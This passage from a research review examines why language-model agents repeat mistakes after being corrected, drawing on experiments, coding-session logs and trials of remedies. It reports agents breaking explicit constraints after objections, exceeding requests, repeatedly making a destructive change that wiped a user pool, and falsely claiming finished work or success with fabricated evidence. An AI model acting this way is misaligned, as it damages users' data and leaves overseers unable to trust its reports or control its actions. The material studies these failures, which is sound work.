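Larger models show a roughly similar pattern with wrong solutions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On difficult science questions from GPQA, one wrong draft lowered the average accuracy of eight open models by 18 percentage points, and a second lowered it by 6 more. On competition maths, the second draft had no consistent effect. The two drafts may have contained different mistakes, so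 these results are stronger evidence about the number of errors than about repetition of the same error.

### Errors in the history, and whether reasoning helps

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of errors from the effect of conversation length. They varied the share of planted errors and compared accuracy at turn 100. The planted errors lowered accuracy in models that did not reason before answering.

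Even when all the earlier totals were right, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 under the same condition. Greater size therefore largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

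Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning protected the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. Training with rewards may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern is in its context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned through each turn afresh, without referring back to its earlier answers.

Cheng and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2026. Wrong drafts lowered most open reasoning models' scores on competition maths by 10 to 20 points. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. Open models still did much worse on most tasks even when the prompt said the draft was wrong and warned against copying its answer.

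Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Software can compare the structures of different solutions. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it than those they wrote without seeing it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. A model can therefore change its answer but keep part of the rejected approach.

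The two studies may have found different results because the models were given different kinds of errors. A reasoning model can ignore a wrong total when it recalculates, since the total is a single number. The wrong drafts were detailed arguments about the same problem, and the instructions told the model to examine them. Most of the drafts came from other models, so the result with drafts does not depend on a model favoring its own output.

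Other work suggests that reasoning gives only partial protection. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from their failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* reports that a reasoning model can start looping without a build-up of errors, although a build-up can make looping worse.

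*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) combines the two effects. It reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, and also proposes that errors become more common with depth when the history is correct:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε(d) is the error rate at step d, ε₀ is the starting rate, γ sets how fast the model's attention to earlier steps decays, and L is the number of steps over which it can usefully track its own work. The estimate for L is in the hundreds of steps, far below the roughly 100,000 tokens that fit in the context.

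### Adding turns or text

In the card-sorting test by de Langis and colleagues, accuracy fell over the 102 cards in all six models, which answered without reasoning. For Qwen2-72B, the correlation between accuracy and position in the conversation was −0.43. This does not show that the number of turns itself caused the decline, because every extra card also added text, another answer that was probably wrong, and sometimes a change of rule. The order of the rules may have contributed too, because the number rule came first and fourth and so appeared earlier on average than the other two.

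*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a record with a code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its answers, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

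In 20 runs, the model never miscounted the records. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers did not clearly increase, although the data from one of the two machines do not rule out a rise of about 60%.

The amount of text doesn't explain the broken count well. The software showed each block only with the current record and left it out of the history, so the context at step 100 was only 14% longer than without the blocks. With a shorter block that listed the codes already seen, the count broke sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. The position or layout of the added text may matter more than its length, but Serval's follow-up test of this was inconclusive.

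Extra text can also weaken a model's checks on its own work. In one experiment, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that two models had written about hard maths problems with a long added input in context. It appended "Wait, let's check everything again." and had the models continue either with or without that input. Without the added input, the models reviewed their solutions for longer and gave better final answers. Both continuations started from the same reasoning, so the number of earlier errors cannot explain the difference.

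### Distance and outdated values

Gumaan also moved the failed call and its error message earlier in the transcript, before several successful steps. This lowered the log-probability of the failed call by only 0.88 nats, about 5% of the original rise. Because the error message moved with the call, the test shows how the influence of a failure fades but not how a correction weakens.

In the second half of Serval's ledger task, the model missed 4% of duplicates whose first copy was 5 or 40 steps back, 25% of those 150 steps back and 10% of those 300 steps back. It missed more at the two longer distances, but the rate did not rise steadily. Long-distance duplicates could only occur late in the task, so distance increased along with total length.

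An agent may have to follow several corrections to the same detail, as when a user changes a meeting date five times. Wang and Sun (2025) tested a similar situation in *Unable to Forget*. Models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape", then had to give the latest value for each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

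Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were outdated values, and with many updates the models also gave values that had never appeared. An instruction to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates per category and shifted the errors toward values just before the instruction. Reasoning helped in only one of four comparisons between related models.

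More updates also meant more text. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and asked about fewer categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but less than 5% accurate when it had to report all 46, so length alone does not explain the errors. But the number of outdated values in the stream also stayed the same, so this control does not isolate interference from them.

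Serval's later results are compatible with interference. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate in 1 of 3,860 cases in the first half of the task and 39 of 3,740 in the second half. Again, the context was also longer in the second half.

Interference is unlikely to explain why an agent ignores a single correction, because the medium-sized and large models that Wang and Sun tested made no mistakes at the lowest number of updates. Interference may matter more in a long session where the user revises the same request many times.

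### Corrections that leave the context

In another of Serval's experiments, the model received a reminder of the correct count, "last valid counter = N", after its first counting error. The irrelevant blocks continued. There were 15 runs with an error to correct:

| Result after one reminder | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never returned to the correct count | 5 |
| Correct briefly, then wrong again within five steps | 1 |
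| Correct for at least five steps, then wrong again | 4 |
| Correct until the end | 4 |
| Too few steps left to tell | 1 |

In the first five runs, the correct number appeared immediately before the new record, but the model continued from its own wrong number. This nearly meets all three conditions for perseveration. The model could evidently use the reminder, because it made no counting errors in 20 runs when the reminder came before every record.

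The relapses, by contrast, don't meet the presence condition, because the correction was no longer in the model's context when they occurred. Repeating the reminder at every step made the context only about 17 tokens longer at step 100, so the software must have dropped each reminder after one use.

Compaction can remove a correction in the same way, but it can also remove text that does harm. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) argues that models reason more reliably from short contexts, so they should regularly summarise their work and continue from the summary. Whether this helps with correction depends on what the summary includes.

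Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what a rewritten history should contain. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same state. They measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the end.

A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the original history.

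The experiment shows that a summary can be worse than the full record if it describes an unresolved problem as solved. The researchers wrote these edits themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often real summaries make this mistake. Copying alone cannot explain the result, because the rewritten history contained the correct value for the model to copy.

### Evidence that drift levels off

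Some evidence suggests that models do not keep getting worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far three open models drifted from GPT-4.1 over conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, the model had to write formally while the user increasingly asked for a conversational style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal.

At each turn, they calculated the divergence D between the two models' probabilities for the next tokens, where zero means no difference. They then related its change to its current value:

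change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. In the customer task, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range, and another model rated the replies about the same or slightly better in later turns.

This counts against the idea that every conversation steadily deteriorates, but it is limited evidence about correction. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so if both became less responsive to the user in the same way, D would not rise. A negative b is also weak evidence of stability, because unusually high values of D would tend to be followed by lower ones even if D fluctuated at random around a slowly rising level. Finally, ten turns is short for an agent that may work for hours.

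A model can also get worse at one task while staying steady at others. Serval's model copied codes and added numbers about as well late in the ledger as early on, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates.

### Hard tasks make long conversations

In records of ordinary use, hard tasks produce both longer conversations and more failures, so length and failure will be correlated even if length has no effect.

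Suppose users correct an agent on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. A correction fails 10% of the time on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, regardless of how many corrections came before. Each conversation ends when a correction works.

| Round of correction | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Corrections that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 35% |
| Second | 10 | 60 | 53% |
| Third | 1 | 36 | 59% |

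The failure rate rises from 35% to 59%, although no agent has become harder to correct. The easy tasks have simply dropped out.

Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. Without successful runs for comparison, these figures cannot show that earlier errors caused the later ones. Comparing several runs of the same task would remove differences in task difficulty, but a run may still be long because something went wrong early.

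The effect of conversation length is also hard to isolate in long demonstrations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon whose actions accumulated in its context and were replaced with a summary every 100 turns. If such an agent starts repeating itself, the cause could be the amount of text, its earlier mistakes, information missing from the summary, or a harder part of the game.

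### An experiment that varies only length

Pakhomov and colleagues' method could separate these causes. Researchers would pause an agent just after one of its own failed actions and add a correct message explaining what to do instead. To meet the ability condition, they would keep only cases where the model succeeds when given the same information without the failed attempt. They would then restore the paused state repeatedly, each time with a different version of the context.

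The extra text would come from successful searches, which add to the transcript without changing any files or solving the task.

| Version | What the context contains | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One failed call, its error message and the correction | – |
| More tokens | The short version, with one 20,000-token search result before the failure | Short |
| More turns | The same amount of text, spread over 100 searches before the failure | More tokens |
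| Greater distance | The 20,000-token result placed between the correction and the next action | More tokens |
| More repetitions | Three copies of the failed call and its error, with the search result cut to keep the total length the same | More tokens |
| Compaction with the correction | A summary that includes the correction | More tokens |
| Compaction without the correction | The same summary with the correction left out | Compaction with the correction |

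The test would mainly measure how often the next action repeats the failed one, follows the correction or does something else. Detecting a rise in repeats from 20% to 30% would take roughly 300 runs of each version if the runs were independent. Serval's results suggest that the form of the extra text may matter as much as its length, which is a reason to use more than one kind. Running the test with reasoning on and off would show whether the protection that Sinha and colleagues found extends to agents that have been explicitly corrected.

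## Records of people correcting agents at work

Records of ordinary work can show how often people correct agents, what they object to and how long problems take to resolve. The largest collections come from software developers who publish their sessions with coding agents.

### Breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded in code editors and on the command line between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did.

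GPT-5.4 read each session and described every breakdown it found, with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each description, which cut the total from 29,896 episodes to 16,118. In many of the rejected descriptions, GPT-5.4 had criticised an agent although the developer had not complained. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

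The table shows the main categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can belong to several categories. The last column is my own comparison with perseveration.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | When it would resemble perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | The developer had already objected to the same violation |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | The agent kept its reading after a clear explanation |
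| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | The agent repeated the claim after seeing evidence against it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | The same fault returned after a failure report |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | The agent kept its diagnosis after evidence ruled it out |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | The agent continued after the developer told it to stop |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | The agent sent the same command after reading the error |

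None of these categories separates a first mistake from one that continued after a correction, so the percentages do not measure perseveration. The first category probably contains the most cases. For example, some agents kept asking for confirmation, or marking tasks as done without approval, after developers had repeatedly told them not to.

Tang and colleagues attributed another 4.3% of episodes to lost context, such as when an agent returned to an earlier interface style. This looks like recurrent perseveration, but a saved chat history cannot show whether the developer's decision about the style was still in the agent's context.

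In most episodes (90.5%), the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, but 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. Among the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after explicit pushback in 91.49% (about 8.5% of all episodes) and corrected itself in 2.99%, while the developer took over in 5.52%.

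The 2.99% figure excludes mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before the developer comments, so it does not estimate how often agents correct themselves. Self-correction was more common where the software reported errors immediately, and it accounted for about a fifth of the resolved episodes with malformed commands.

### A destructive change that came back

One of the 11 most damaging episodes shows how hard it is to identify perseveration from a log. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The accounts were in a "user pool" in Amazon Cognito, an online service for managing logins, and the developer controlled the pool with Terraform, a program that changes online services to match a written configuration. The agent's edit to the configuration replaced the user pool.

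At turn 21, the developer, swearing heavily, told the agent that this was the wrong solution and had destroyed user data. At turn 23, the developer reported an error showing that the agent's changes would have deleted the pool again. The agent admitted that it had just tried to modify the pool again and added, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely."

| Condition | Was it met? |
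|---|---|
| Presence | Almost certainly. The developer's complaint came immediately before the agent's next turn. |
| Sufficiency | Partly. The complaint ruled out replacing the pool, but did not identify which settings would cause Terraform to replace it. |
| Ability | Probably. The agent could have left the pool alone and proposed a plan, which the developer later told it to do. |

This was stuck-in-set perseveration if the agent knew that its second edit would replace the pool, but a new mistake with the same result if it had chosen a different setting that it believed was safe. Tang and colleagues do not print the second edit, so their account fits both explanations. They list the outcome as unknown, which is reasonable because an agent's promise to stop is not evidence that it did.

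### How often users push back

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. Tang and colleagues used an early version as part of their data. Baumann and colleagues count three kinds of message as pushback:

- *Correction*: the user supplies missing information or changes the direction, as in "you changed the wrong file".
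- *Rejection*: the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead, as in "undo that".
- *Failure report*: the user says that the result does not work, as in "it's still crashing".

In the first release, from April 2026, users of the coding agent Claude Code pushed back after 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%. By September, the collection had roughly tripled to almost 18,000 sessions, in which users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted in 4.5% of turns, for a combined rate of 50.2%. The pushback rates combine all three kinds of message.

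These rates are far too high to use as estimates of perseveration, because a user changing their mind ("actually, let's do X instead") counts as a correction even if the agent made no mistake. The model that labelled the messages also agreed with human judgements on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases.

Tang and colleagues' rates are much lower, at 0.132 episodes per user message in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. They counted each breakdown once, however many messages the developer needed to address it, and included only failures to follow the developer's instructions or intentions. These different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies.

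Some sessions in SWE-chat look like perseveration. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections from the user. The session scored 10 out of 100 for success.

### Why people step in

People also correct agents for reasons unrelated to repetition. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants each completed 20 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or override. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest.

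The participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. The first was to correct an error or rescue a stuck agent, such as one that kept repeating invalid or redundant actions. The second was that the agent had missed a preference, such as a price limit. The third was to take over when a page was too complicated for the agent, or to prevent a mistake that would be hard to undo. Guo and colleagues do not report how common each reason was.

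When an agent was looping, participants typically carried out a few steps themselves and then let the task continue, so the records do not show whether a typed correction would have ended the loop. Some monitoring systems now detect loops and intervene automatically, which removes more of these cases from the evidence on human correction.

Interruptions do not always follow a failure. In SWE-chat, the command an agent uses to leave planning mode made up only 0.1% of tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often stopped the agent after it had made a plan but before it had changed any code.

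### Repeated requests and poor first instructions

A user may have to ask twice because the first request was unclear. Participants in the web study often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else. Tang and colleagues attributed 15% of all episodes to an unclear or incomplete instruction. Among episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted, the share was 44%.

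In one example, a developer asked whether a page of internet memes could have pagination, which usually means dividing a long list into numbered pages. The agent instead made the list load more items as the user scrolled. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent explained that there was no need to. The agent had kept its interpretation, but the developer's question did not clearly rule it out, so the case does not meet the sufficiency condition.

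An agent can also go wrong when the first request is clear. A user in SWE-chat asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and sent the same request again, word for word. The original wording was therefore adequate, though a single wrong turn is not perseveration.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check what the second request added to the first and what the agent did afterward. The reason for a breakdown is often missing from the log. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of their episodes.

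### Whether silence means success

A developer who stops complaining may be satisfied, but may also have given up or fixed the problem by hand. In the first SWE-chat release, people deleted about 42% of agent-written code before saving the final version, not counting sessions in which a person wrote all of the saved code. These deletions leave no message in the conversation, and they do not always indicate a fault, since a developer may delete a useful experiment.

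Some people also intervene much less than others. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they stepped in, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users tended to step in late and finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often, while "collaborative" users made brief corrections and returned control to the agent. With only 20 participants, these groups are a rough description, but they show that one person can repeatedly correct agent behaviour that another doesn't correct at all.

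Baumann and colleagues point out that the logging tool does not publish a session if the user abandons everything the agent produced, so the worst sessions may be missing. Tang and colleagues expect people to report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so many episodes with unknown outcomes may have ended well. These biases work in opposite directions, and the logs give no way to estimate their size.

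### Recovery without a person

Once a person corrects an agent, nobody can observe what it would have done without the correction. Benchmark runs give some indication, because no user is present to intervene. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,794 runs of seven models from 2025, in three harnesses, on 89 command-line tasks. The agents failed in 1,184 of those runs.

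Of the successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Every failed run also contained an error, so about 27% of the runs with an error still succeeded without human help. This is much higher than the 2.99% in Tang and colleagues' study, but the 27% covers all errors on benchmark tasks, while the 2.99% covers resolved breakdowns that a developer had noticed.

For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues identified the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. The deciding error typically came at step 7 and the point of no return around step 12. Agents received visible signs of an error about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But they responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

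This gap probably overstates the effect of responding to errors. In a successful run, recovery remains possible until the end, so the agent has longer to respond. In failed runs, the first visible sign typically appeared around step 16, when it was already too late. The researchers also chose the point of no return in hindsight, so it marks when recovery stopped happening, not necessarily when it became impossible.

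After that point, agents in failed runs mainly did one of five things:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

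Repeating the same approach is the closest match to perseveration. An agent that tries different repairs for the wrong problem may also be perseverating on its diagnosis, but only if something in the context has ruled that diagnosis out.

In one run, an agent using a Gemini model had to create a shared folder and some user accounts. It used `sudo`, a command that runs another command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". It used `sudo` again at steps 2 and 3 and got the same message. At step 4, it wrote that it would create the accounts without `sudo`, then sent the same command with `sudo` still in it. Luria's factory worker similarly stated the rhythm she was supposed to tap while tapping something else. The agent later stopped using `sudo` without a person's help.

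Logs record what an agent did after a user corrected it, but not what it would have done without the correction. To test whether a correction was necessary, researchers could restore the session to the moment before the correction, then continue it many times with and without the user's message.

### Settling a false report

When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, the user has to correct both the report and the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how long these corrections take in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They used SWE-chat episodes that Tang and colleagues had classified as misreporting, keeping only those where a user challenged the agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

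In the traceable cases, settling the problem took a mean of 4.29 user turns and a median of 3. The slowest tenth took nine or more turns. The agents spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running tools, but half of the cases took less than about six minutes. These figures include finishing or repairing the work as well as correcting the report.

An agent can take several exchanges to fix a problem without resisting correction. In one case, the agent reported "Done" after combining two versions of some code, but the user noticed that the proposed change still showed conflicts. The agent sent its work again under a different branch name. When that made no difference, it changed its approach, eventually discovered that it had been sending the work to the wrong copy of the project, and fixed the problem.

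In another case, the user reported "still failing in CI" (the automatic tests that run on new code) after several attempted fixes. This could be perseveration if the agent kept using an approach that the test results had ruled out, but the fixes could equally have been reasonable attempts at a difficult problem.

The sample leaves out agents that never acknowledged their mistake, which may include those most resistant to correction. It also leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. To estimate how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

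When an agent falsely reports that it has fixed a fault, later correction may also be harder because the claim stays in the transcript. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when an edited history presented an unresolved error as correct, but nobody has tested whether agents' own false reports have the same effect.

### Do stronger models need fewer corrections?

Developers may give stronger models harder work, so comparing models in ordinary logs can be misleading. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving seven models the same 109 tasks, rebuilt from real coding sessions. Another language model played the user. After each turn, it could stay silent or send a message based on what the original user had wanted.

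The researchers then calculated a correction score for each run:

correction score = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

Telling the agent that its work is wrong, incomplete or off track counts as an explicit correction, while only suggesting doubt counts as a nudge. A run with one correction and two nudges scores 1.4. The table gives each model's average score and the percentage of runs in which its final code passed.

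| Model | Runs passed | Correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two measures was −0.92, so stronger models needed fewer corrections. With only seven models, the correlation depends heavily on the weakest, MiniMax-2.7. Without that model, I calculate a correlation of about −0.81 from the rounded figures. The models ranked second to fifth had almost the same correction score, and even the strongest needed more than one correction per task on average.

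People shown sessions with a real and a simulated user side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated user could not interrupt an agent during a turn, and its design discouraged repeated messages. A real user might send a stuck agent the same correction five times, so the score may underestimate the harm from perseveration.

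Needing fewer corrections is also different from responding better to each one. Suppose a model makes m mistakes per task, and each correction works with probability q. If the user repeats a correction until it works, the average number of corrections is m/q. Ignoring nudges, there are at least two ways to get the scores of the strongest and weakest models:

| Explanation | Claude Opus 4.8 | MiniMax-2.7 |
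|---|---|---|
| Corrections work equally well, but one model makes fewer mistakes | 0.97 mistakes, 70% of corrections work | 1.52 mistakes, 70% of corrections work |
| Both models make equally many mistakes, but one responds better | 1 mistake, 72% of corrections work | 1 mistake, 46% of corrections work |

Only the second explanation would mean that the stronger model perseverates less. Changes over time are also ambiguous. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message became less common between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Part of the decline may come from the growing use of command-line agents, which had fewer breakdowns per message. To find out whether agents have become easier to redirect, researchers would need to record whether the same fault remained after each correction.

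## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to make an agent easier to redirect by changing the text it reads, the tokens it may produce, its weights or the advice it gets. A remedy can reduce an agent's repetition without raising its success rate, or the other way around, but few trials measure both.

### Changing the transcript or blocking the call

Gumaan measured both in the simulated office, with Qwen2.5-0.5B acting freely on 24 tasks. It had up to six steps per task and always picked its most probable next token. Six versions of the harness differed in the model's input or in which calls it could write.

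One version blocked exact repeats of failed calls. When the model had written all but the last token of a call that had already failed, the harness set the probability of that token to zero. Blocking the first token instead would also have ruled out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way.

In the table, a repeat is a failed action identical to an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used up its steps and had repeated an action. The clean restart deleted only the failed step.

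| Harness | Repeats, as a share of failed actions | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction added | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Failed call blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and blocking together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Clean restart | 80% | 67% | 33% |

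Blocking clearly reduced repetition, with or without the description. The description alone probably did too, but the confidence interval for its effect just includes zero. Neither helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction increased the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was unclear.

Gumaan leaves the cause open, but it may be that the instruction was in the prompt from the start. It could therefore also prevent first mistakes, which would raise success without making the model any better at recovering. The model's choices were deterministic, so its runs under the other five harnesses must have been identical until the first failed call. After a clean restart, the model had the same context and made the same call again, so it could solve only the eight tasks in which no call failed, and the other 16 all ended in loops. The standard transcript and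 the blocking harness each rescued two of those 16 tasks, and the description rescued none.

The standard transcript also led to far fewer repeats than the clean restart. The written record of a failure therefore seems to have helped the model avoid repeating its own mistakes, even though copying had made it more likely to repeat planted mistakes in the token-level measurements.

Blocking can hide repetition as well as prevent it. In the run where the model kept sending a rejected file-writing call, blocking made it add pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. Each call was then different, so the run's repeat count was zero even though the model was still making the same mistake. Gumaan also counted repeats after putting each call's arguments in a standard order, but that count also misses repeats that differ by an extra argument.

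The two remedies address different causes. Replacing the failed call with a description kept the model from copying it, but the blocking rule still triggered about half as often as with the standard transcript, because the model often worked out the same call again from the original request.

### Whether to restart

The clean restart did worst in that comparison, but Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model of an agent that makes T tool calls in a row and fails if any of them goes wrong. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the failure stays in the context and "contaminates" the next one, so each call fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances that a first attempt and a later attempt succeed are:

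p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then:

P(K) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang estimated the error rates from figures published by Verdent, a company whose coding agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt has eight steps, ε₀ is 0.034 and ε₁ is 0.239, which is 7.1 times as high. The table applies these rates to 100 tasks.

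| Tasks solved | Failure stays in the context | Context cleared, attempts independent |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| On the second | 2.7 | 18.2 |
| On the third | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Total | 81.2 | 98.6 |

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but this is weak support because the model has two adjustable success rates and only two figures to match. The ratio depends mainly on the assumption that contamination caused the whole shortfall. The assumption of eight steps has little effect, since 50 steps would give a ratio of 7.8.

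Some or all of the shortfall in Verdent's figures could come from hard tasks. Yang also reports results for USEagent, another coding agent, which started every attempt afresh. It solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts had been independent. Yang attributes this gap to differences in task difficulty. Applying the contamination formula to these figures would make the success rate appear to fall from 33% on the first attempt to 7% on later ones, even though there was no contamination.

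The same reasoning explains why restarting did so badly in the simulated office. Let s be the probability that a fresh attempt solves a particular task. Among tasks where the first attempt failed, the chance that a clean retry works is:

(average of s − average of s²) / (1 − average of s)

In each row below, half of all first attempts succeed.

| How success varies between tasks | Clean retry works |
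|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 18% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 0% |

Yang's advice assumes the case in the first row, while deterministic decoding produces the case in the last row. An agent that samples its tokens with some randomness usually falls between the two. Gumaan accepts that sampling would supply the variation that a clean restart lacks.

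The two results are therefore compatible. A restart makes sense if the agent sometimes succeeds at the task and its choices vary between attempts. If they don't vary, something in the context has to change, and Gumaan adds that the change should not be the failed action itself. Gumaan's condition is less certain, since in the games study a full record prevented more repeats of likely moves than a description did. Neither study included the direct test, which would be to run the same agent with random sampling, both with the failed attempt kept in context and with it removed.

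A restart also has to undo what the failed attempt changed. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when their history no longer showed an error that was still in the planning grid. A coding agent that restarts without reverting its broken edits may face the same problem.

### Training with single-turn anchors

Changes to the harness do not change the model's tendencies. Chen and colleagues instead tried to reduce contextual inertia by training four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same conversation and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

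They kept only conversations where the model did better if it got all the information in one message, then scored each answer with:

R = V + S / G

V is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and G is the number of answers the model wrote. To calculate S, the "single-turn anchor", the researchers gave the original model all the correct information in one message and measured the probability it assigned to each token of the answer. S is the geometric mean of these probabilities. A model that has seen only the correct figures should assign a lower probability to an answer that relies on figures the user has since corrected, so that answer should get a lower S.

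Dividing by G keeps the anchor from outweighing correctness. With eight answers (G = 8), a right answer with an S of 0.5 scores about 1.06, and a wrong one with an S of 0.9 scores about 0.11.

The most relevant test used maths problems in which the user corrected wrong figures. The table gives the percentage of right final answers.

| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers only | With anchors |
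|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations, and the anchor added at most two points. It added more, 4 to 8 points on maths, when the user supplied information in pieces without correcting anything. The anchor may be most useful when no software can check the answers, since training on it alone worked about as well as training on both parts of the reward.

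The training method matters. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made all four models worse at using the corrections. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 58.5% to 36.8%.

After training the models with anchors, Chen and colleagues again had GPT-4o compare final answers with the preceding replies. The answers remained similar to those replies in conversations that the original model had finished correctly, but became less similar in those it had got wrong. This is better than a general tendency to change, which would also have made the models abandon good work. However, similarity is only a rough measure of repeated mistakes.

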